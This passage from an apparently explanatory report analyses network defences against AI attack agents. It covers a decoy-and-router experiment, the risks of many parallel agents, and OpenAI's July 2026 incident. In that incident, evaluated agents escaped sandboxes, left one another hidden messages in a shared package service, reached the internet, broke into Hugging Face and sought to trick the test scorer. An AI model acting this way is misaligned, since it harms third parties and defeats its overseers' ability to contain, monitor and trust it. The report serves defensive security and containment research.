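1. Before the application goes live, two AI agents read its code, list the parts most likely to be attacked and plan lures, such as fake pages and fake passwords.
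2. A router, which is ordinary software with fixed rules, watches each client. It confirms a client as an attacker if the client uses a fake password, opens a fake page or sends an apparent attack to one of the listed parts.
3. The router sends every later request from a confirmed attacker to an isolated copy of the application, which has its own storage and a fake secret.

The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack framework that Roh and colleagues ran on a DeepSeek model. ARTEX came out in July 2026, and criminals and spies were using it by late August. Each attacker received an application's address and a list of possible goals, such as reading a secret file, but no description of the flaw. It attacked every application once with no defence, once with the planned lures and once with an extended defence. The extended defence had stricter router rules and a model that added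 new lures during the attack. Roh and colleagues planned 300 runs and obtained 288 valid ones.

| Attacker and applications | Real target compromised, no defence | Planned lures | Extended defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 applications | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new applications | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The 20 new applications are the fairest test, because Roh and colleagues developed the defence on the other 40, with Opus 4.8 as the attacker. ARTEX broke into 30 applications that had no defence, and each of these also had a valid run with the planned lures in place. None of the 30 runs with lures succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as 11.6%.

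In 61 of the 120 defended ARTEX tasks, the attack succeeded against the copy while the real application stayed intact. With the planned lures, the router typically needed five or six requests, and 20 to 27 seconds, to confirm ARTEX as an attacker. Until then, the router sent requests to the real application, and in two runs apparent attacks reached it but did no harm.

ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of the 120 defended tasks. In 20 of these it had no working attack, and the lure alone had misled it. In five reports, it labelled one planted item a decoy but presented another as real. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 defended runs. The two attackers differed in their models, tools and instructions, so it isn't clear which of these made Opus 4.8 harder to fool.

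Roh and colleagues summarise two other systems that leave the real flaw within reach. AgentSnare leads agents to a fake machine with a trail of clues, and its developers reported no successful attack on the real target in 15 tasks. AgentTrap, which places fake entry points beside the real one, only reduced attack success from 95.8% to 79.2%. Nobody has compared the three systems on the same tasks under the same conditions, so these figures don't show which is best.

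Roh and colleagues also didn't test the obvious alternative of disconnecting the client as soon as the router confirms it. Disconnecting might protect the real application just as well, and it would take fewer resources than running a copy. But running a copy lets the defender see what the attacker was trying to do.

To contain an agent inside a network, the router would also have to identify which requests came from the same client. The experiment didn't test this, because it gave each attacker its own connection. Giving each agent a separate cryptographic identity would help, but an agent that took over the build server, B, in the six-node network would reach the code repository, C, under B's identity. If the router then confirmed B as an attacker, it would also send legitimate builds to the copy.

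False alarms could also make users lose work. The router never moves a client back, so a user it wrongly confirmed as an attacker would keep working in the copy, and nothing they did would reach the real application. In 117 tests, a program that followed links on the protected applications was never mistaken for an attacker, but it didn't log in, search or upload anything.

### The comparison that is missing

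None of these tests compares a frontier AI agent's attacks on the same network with and without hidden services, microsegmentation or address shuffling. This is the main gap in the evidence, because those are the defences that most directly limit what an agent can find and reach.

Zero Energy shows that an agent can get through a network that follows many recommended practices. It doesn't show which of those practices, if any, slowed the agent down. Mamun and colleagues had a segmented network but no unsegmented one to compare it with. They also point out that researchers know little about how agents perform against defences that respond to them.

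The missing experiment would be fairly cheap to run once someone has built the network. If an agent solved a range in 12 of 12 runs without the defence and in 6 of 12 with every service hidden, the p-value would be about 0.01, so 24 runs would be enough to detect an effect of that size. Those runs would cost about $4,000 in model usage at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, or somewhat more if the defence makes attacks longer. The agent should start on a machine inside the network, with the credentials it would need for a normal job.

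### Many agents at once

Defences designed to stop human attackers rely on those attackers having limited time and attention, forgetting things, lacking keys and being afraid of getting caught. A single AI agent has some of these limits too, but an attacker can run many agents in parallel and let them share what they find.

AI attackers already run in parallel and keep information between tasks. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Given their median and minimum lengths, its 12 runs must have taken a total of at least 124 hours, so some must have overlapped. ARTEX keeps its database from one task to the next. In 147 of 176 recorded runs, its tools returned records of other tasks, and in 22 of those runs the records included an earlier attempt on the same flaw.

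A hundred agents can search a list of addresses about a hundred times as fast as one, if the network can carry the traffic. This makes a small address space even easier to search but makes little difference for a very large one. A million agents each sending 1,000 probes a second would still need about 290 years on average to find one fixed address among 2^64.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models, found that the models made about the same amount of additional progress each time the computing budget grew by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker can therefore make up for commands wasted on decoys by paying for more computing. If decoys absorbed 90% of the commands in an attack that would otherwise cost $168, the cost would rise to about $1,700, which many attackers could afford.

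Alarms from decoys are more robust, but they may give no advance warning when agents work in parallel. If C is hidden among nine identical decoys, a single agent that tries the ten machines in random order touches an average of 4.5 decoys before it reaches C. Ten agents could try all ten machines at once, so the defender would get all nine alarms at the same moment as the attack on C. In the Tularosa study, by contrast, every participant who faced decoys set off an alarm before reporting a successful exploit.

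**Memory.** Findings that an agent stores outside its own machine survive when the defender rebuilds that machine. Agents that share findings can also spread mistakes, since one that mistakes a planted secret for a real one may pass it on to all the others. An expired address is useless to every agent that has it.

A thousand agents without a key are no better at breaking good cryptography than one, but they are more likely to find an exposed key. If each agent independently had a 1% chance of finding one, a hundred agents would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. The real figure would probably be lower, because copies of the same model tend to look in the same places. In summer 2026, models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more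 than defenders* (2026).

**Fear of detection.** An attacker with many agents can keep going after losing some of them, and the rest can learn from how the others were detected. The defender has an advantage inside the network because the agents can act only through the machines and accounts they control. If a hundred agents all work through the same machine or account, cutting it off stops all of them.

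| Defence | Attacker limit it relies on | Does the limit hold for many agents that share findings? |
|---|---|---|
| hidden services | lack of keys | yes, until one agent gets a key that the others can use |
| zero trust and microsegmentation | lack of keys | yes for blocked connections, but more agents can look for flaws in the permitted ones |
| capabilities limited to one task | lack of keys | yes, if agents can't pass their tokens to each other |
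| address shuffling, few addresses | time | no |
| address shuffling, 64-bit space | time | yes for blind searches, no if an agent can look up the address |
| changing routes or software | time | mostly no, because agents can make many attempts at once |
| rebuilding machines | memory | no, if the agents keep their findings elsewhere |
| decoys that only delay | attention | no |
| decoys that trigger an automatic cut-off | attention | partly, if the cut-off is fast and covers every account the agents use |
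| moving attackers to an isolated copy | attention | partly, if the router recognises each agent before its attack works |
| visible monitoring and warnings about decoys | fear of detection | no, if the attacker can afford to lose agents |

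## A documented failure: OpenAI's research network in July 2026

In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI reached the internet through a shared package service that they had permission to use, and later entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report in August that describes the network, the alerts and the response in detail, but there is no second network for comparison because this wasn't a controlled test.

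The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure their full ability. An unreleased research model, trained to be persistent, accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. No outsider had hijacked them. In its first disclosure, OpenAI thought the agents wanted the test's solutions. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later found that the agents could already produce the answers. They mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That information was outside OpenAI's network, so control of outbound traffic was especially important.

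### The intended boundary

Each run had its own container, an isolated environment with tools such as a command line. OpenAI controlled network access separately from the container, and the containers in this evaluation had no direct internet access. Agents installed software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally and that worked like the package mirror in the six-node network. Some other workloads could also read web content through a centrally controlled cache. Many workloads logged in to the package service with the same credential.

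In the graph below, A1 and A2 are two agents' containers, P is the package service, I is the internet and H is Hugging Face.

```
A1 → P → I → H
A2 → P
```

The route from A1 through P to the internet is a transitive path. A1 and A2 could also each write to P and read what the other had written, although the graph has no arrow between them and OpenAI intended agents on separate tasks to work alone. In May, agents began using the shared credential to leave one another messages there, without exploiting any flaw. If n containers can all write to and read from one service, n(n − 1)/2 pairs of them can communicate. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July, which makes 719,400 possible pairs. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. To keep agents isolated, a defender therefore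 has to look for shared storage as well as connections.

The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An agent with plenty of computing time and a task it can't solve also has a reason to try everything it can reach, including the package service.

### How long detection took

| Date | What the agents did | What the defenders did |
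|---|---|---|
| 26 May | reached the internet through the package service | an OpenAI team noticed some of this at about that time |
| 27 June | scanned ports in the research network | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–6 July | overloaded the package service | OpenAI found signs of unauthorised administrator access and rebuilt the service |
| 8 July | regained internet access | OpenAI did not notice |
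| 11–13 July | broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, and staff began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI publicly disclosed its role |

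By early July, people at OpenAI had each seen part of the problem. The June responders had traced the port scan to the evaluation and knew that agents were exchanging messages through the package service. But the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

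The rebuild fixed the flaws OpenAI knew about. Staff removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked some routes into the service and restricted what agents could ask it to do. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. But agents could still contact the service, which could still contact the internet. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

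Another eleven and a half days passed before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents. Hugging Face detected the intrusion faster, although much of it happened over a weekend. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its detection system uses a language model to sort security signals, and a combination of signals exposed the attack. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

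The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, took control of a machine that hosted the package service, and created an administrator account on the service.

### What held and what failed

On 9 July, an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to contact the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls still blocked it. They presumably ran somewhere the agent didn't control. The agent went through the package service instead.

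Narrow permissions also limited the agents in some cases. At Hugging Face, one agent obtained the temporary credentials of a single production machine. It could read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for broader listings and stored secrets. Agents on other machines found more powerful credentials. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access in several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. A tightly limited credential gives little protection if an agent can get a stronger one from the same machine.

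The agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing provider. The application required no login. Modal's isolation between that customer and the rest of its platform held, but the agents could still reach other systems from the customer's container.

Hugging Face protected its code repositories with network-level safeguards that relied on its private network. These safeguards failed after the agents took credentials for that network, connected an outside machine to it, and downloaded four private repositories. The network accepted the machine because it had a valid credential, and being inside the network then helped the machine get past the safeguards.

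Isolation between containers and their host machines also failed. Kahn and Forlini note in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (2026) that OpenAI had already reported sandbox escapes by the same unreleased model in other tests. On 19 July, agents left their container, took over its host machine and then gained control of the whole cluster. This let them change the boundary, and they created public entry points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet. The secrets they read that day included credentials for both the package service and OpenAI's security monitoring tool. These defences should have been independent, but their credentials were kept in the same store.

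### Would other defences have helped?

Nobody has rerun the incident on a different network, so the answers here are the author's inferences from the published accounts.

Hiding services would probably have changed little where the boundary first failed. The package service had to respond to the agents, and Hugging Face's public services have to respond to everyone. Hiding might have helped elsewhere, because the port scan in June would have found fewer machines and the application on Modal would have been closed to agents without a key.

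**Address changes** would have helped even less, because the agents could have looked up the package service's current address, and Hugging Face's address is public. The July rebuild is a better guide to what scheduled changes could have achieved. It gave the agents a clean service and erased their messages, but the effect lasted only about two days. Rebuilding a server also doesn't undo training, so some of what the agents had learned may have survived in the model itself. OpenAI notes that the research model had trained while agents had the message board and internet access.

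Agents also left key material behind. On 19 July, another OpenAI model found it during a separate test and used it to create a new administrator credential, as Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). More frequent rebuilds would have helped only if OpenAI had also cleared the storage and replaced the keys.

**Separate credentials** would have helped in May. If each workload had used its own credential, limited to reading packages, agents could not have written messages with a shared one. Responders could also have seen which run was making each request and cut off only that run. But OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July, and the agents still came back and could leave messages in the rebuilt service without logging in. Separate credentials help only if the service requires one for every action that matters.

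Short-lived credentials might have made more difference at Hugging Face. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset, all with write access to the platform, and shared them with the other agents. Credentials that expired after an hour would probably have been useless by the time anyone found them.

**Removing transitive paths** would have helped most. A read-only copy with no outbound access, as in the six-node example, would have closed the agents' route through the package service. Enforcing the read-only rule from outside the service would also have kept agents from leaving messages or altering the contents. Agents did replace a trusted item in the service's store with one of their own, although OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it.

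This would not have closed every route. OpenAI intended the web cache to give agents controlled access to web content, but in May, agents in an unrelated workload had used it to write to Hugging Face. With more than a thousand agents sharing what they found, one remaining route could have been enough. OpenAI would also have had to remove the cache's outbound access, or limit it to requests that couldn't send data out.

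Decoys might have shortened the eleven and a half days. If OpenAI had stored a fake administrator credential beside the real ones, an attempt to use it would have been a clear warning. The agents stole real administrator keys on 13 July, six days before the alert. But OpenAI had already received an alarm in June, and its responders roughly understood the cause. When an evaluation asks agents to attack software, staff may take signs of an attack to mean the test is working, so a decoy would also have needed a rule, such as stopping the run automatically after any contact.

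### The redesign

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the evaluation from running and at first denied all outbound traffic from its research sandboxes. It later removed the package service from the sandboxes. Responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training based on rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

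OpenAI's new design assumes that an agent may take over any single workload, service or machine. High-risk code must run in virtual machines, which isolate it from the host more strongly than containers do. Outbound traffic may go only to approved destinations. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet at all, either directly or through other systems. If a task needs web content, they can get it only from a cached service.

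Two separate layers enforce these limits, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster's infrastructure. Further controls are supposed to prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries, as the agents did on 19 July. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that sandboxes can still reach.

Two layers are much better than one only if they fail independently. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of getting past each layer. If the failures are independent, it gets past both with a probability of 0.05², or 0.25%. Now add a 1% chance that the agent finds something that defeats both layers at once, such as an administrator credential that works on both:

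```
0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05² ≈ 0.0125
```

The agent's chance rises fivefold, to about 1.25%, and most of that comes from the shared weakness. Keeping the two layers' credentials in separate places may therefore reduce the risk more than strengthening either layer would.

To improve detection, OpenAI is adding sensors on individual machines, decoys that act as tripwires (discussed above), and automated probes that regularly test whether the controls still work. It is building tools that let responders stop every evaluation of a given type at once. It also plans to have its own models attack the boundary continuously. In August, this was still partly a plan, and the first tests relied on existing security teams.

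### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI restarted its large paused training run on 28 August under the new requirements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, adds that workloads stayed paused until they met the stricter rules for Astra.

Security experts argued in July that ordinary network restrictions might no longer be enough for the most capable models, and that developers might have to test them in fully disconnected environments (Alspach, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI has since moved in that direction, saying on 23 October that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

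The best evidence on the redesign is OpenAI's post *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published the same day. It describes an "offline world" for training and evaluation, and tests in which the company's strongest models attacked that environment's boundaries. It groups their findings under three headings: escaping hardened virtual machines, finding novel paths to the internet, and communicating across isolated tasks. The old network had failed in the same three ways, which suggests the strengthened one still had gaps of each kind when the tests began.

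Finding those gaps in a test is much better than finding them after an intrusion, which supports OpenAI's decision to attack its own boundary. But finding them doesn't show how many remain. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how often the attacking models still crossed the boundary after each fix, how much computing power they used, and what access they started with. OpenAI published a further account of its safeguards in November. EconoTimes' summary of it, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), reports that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.
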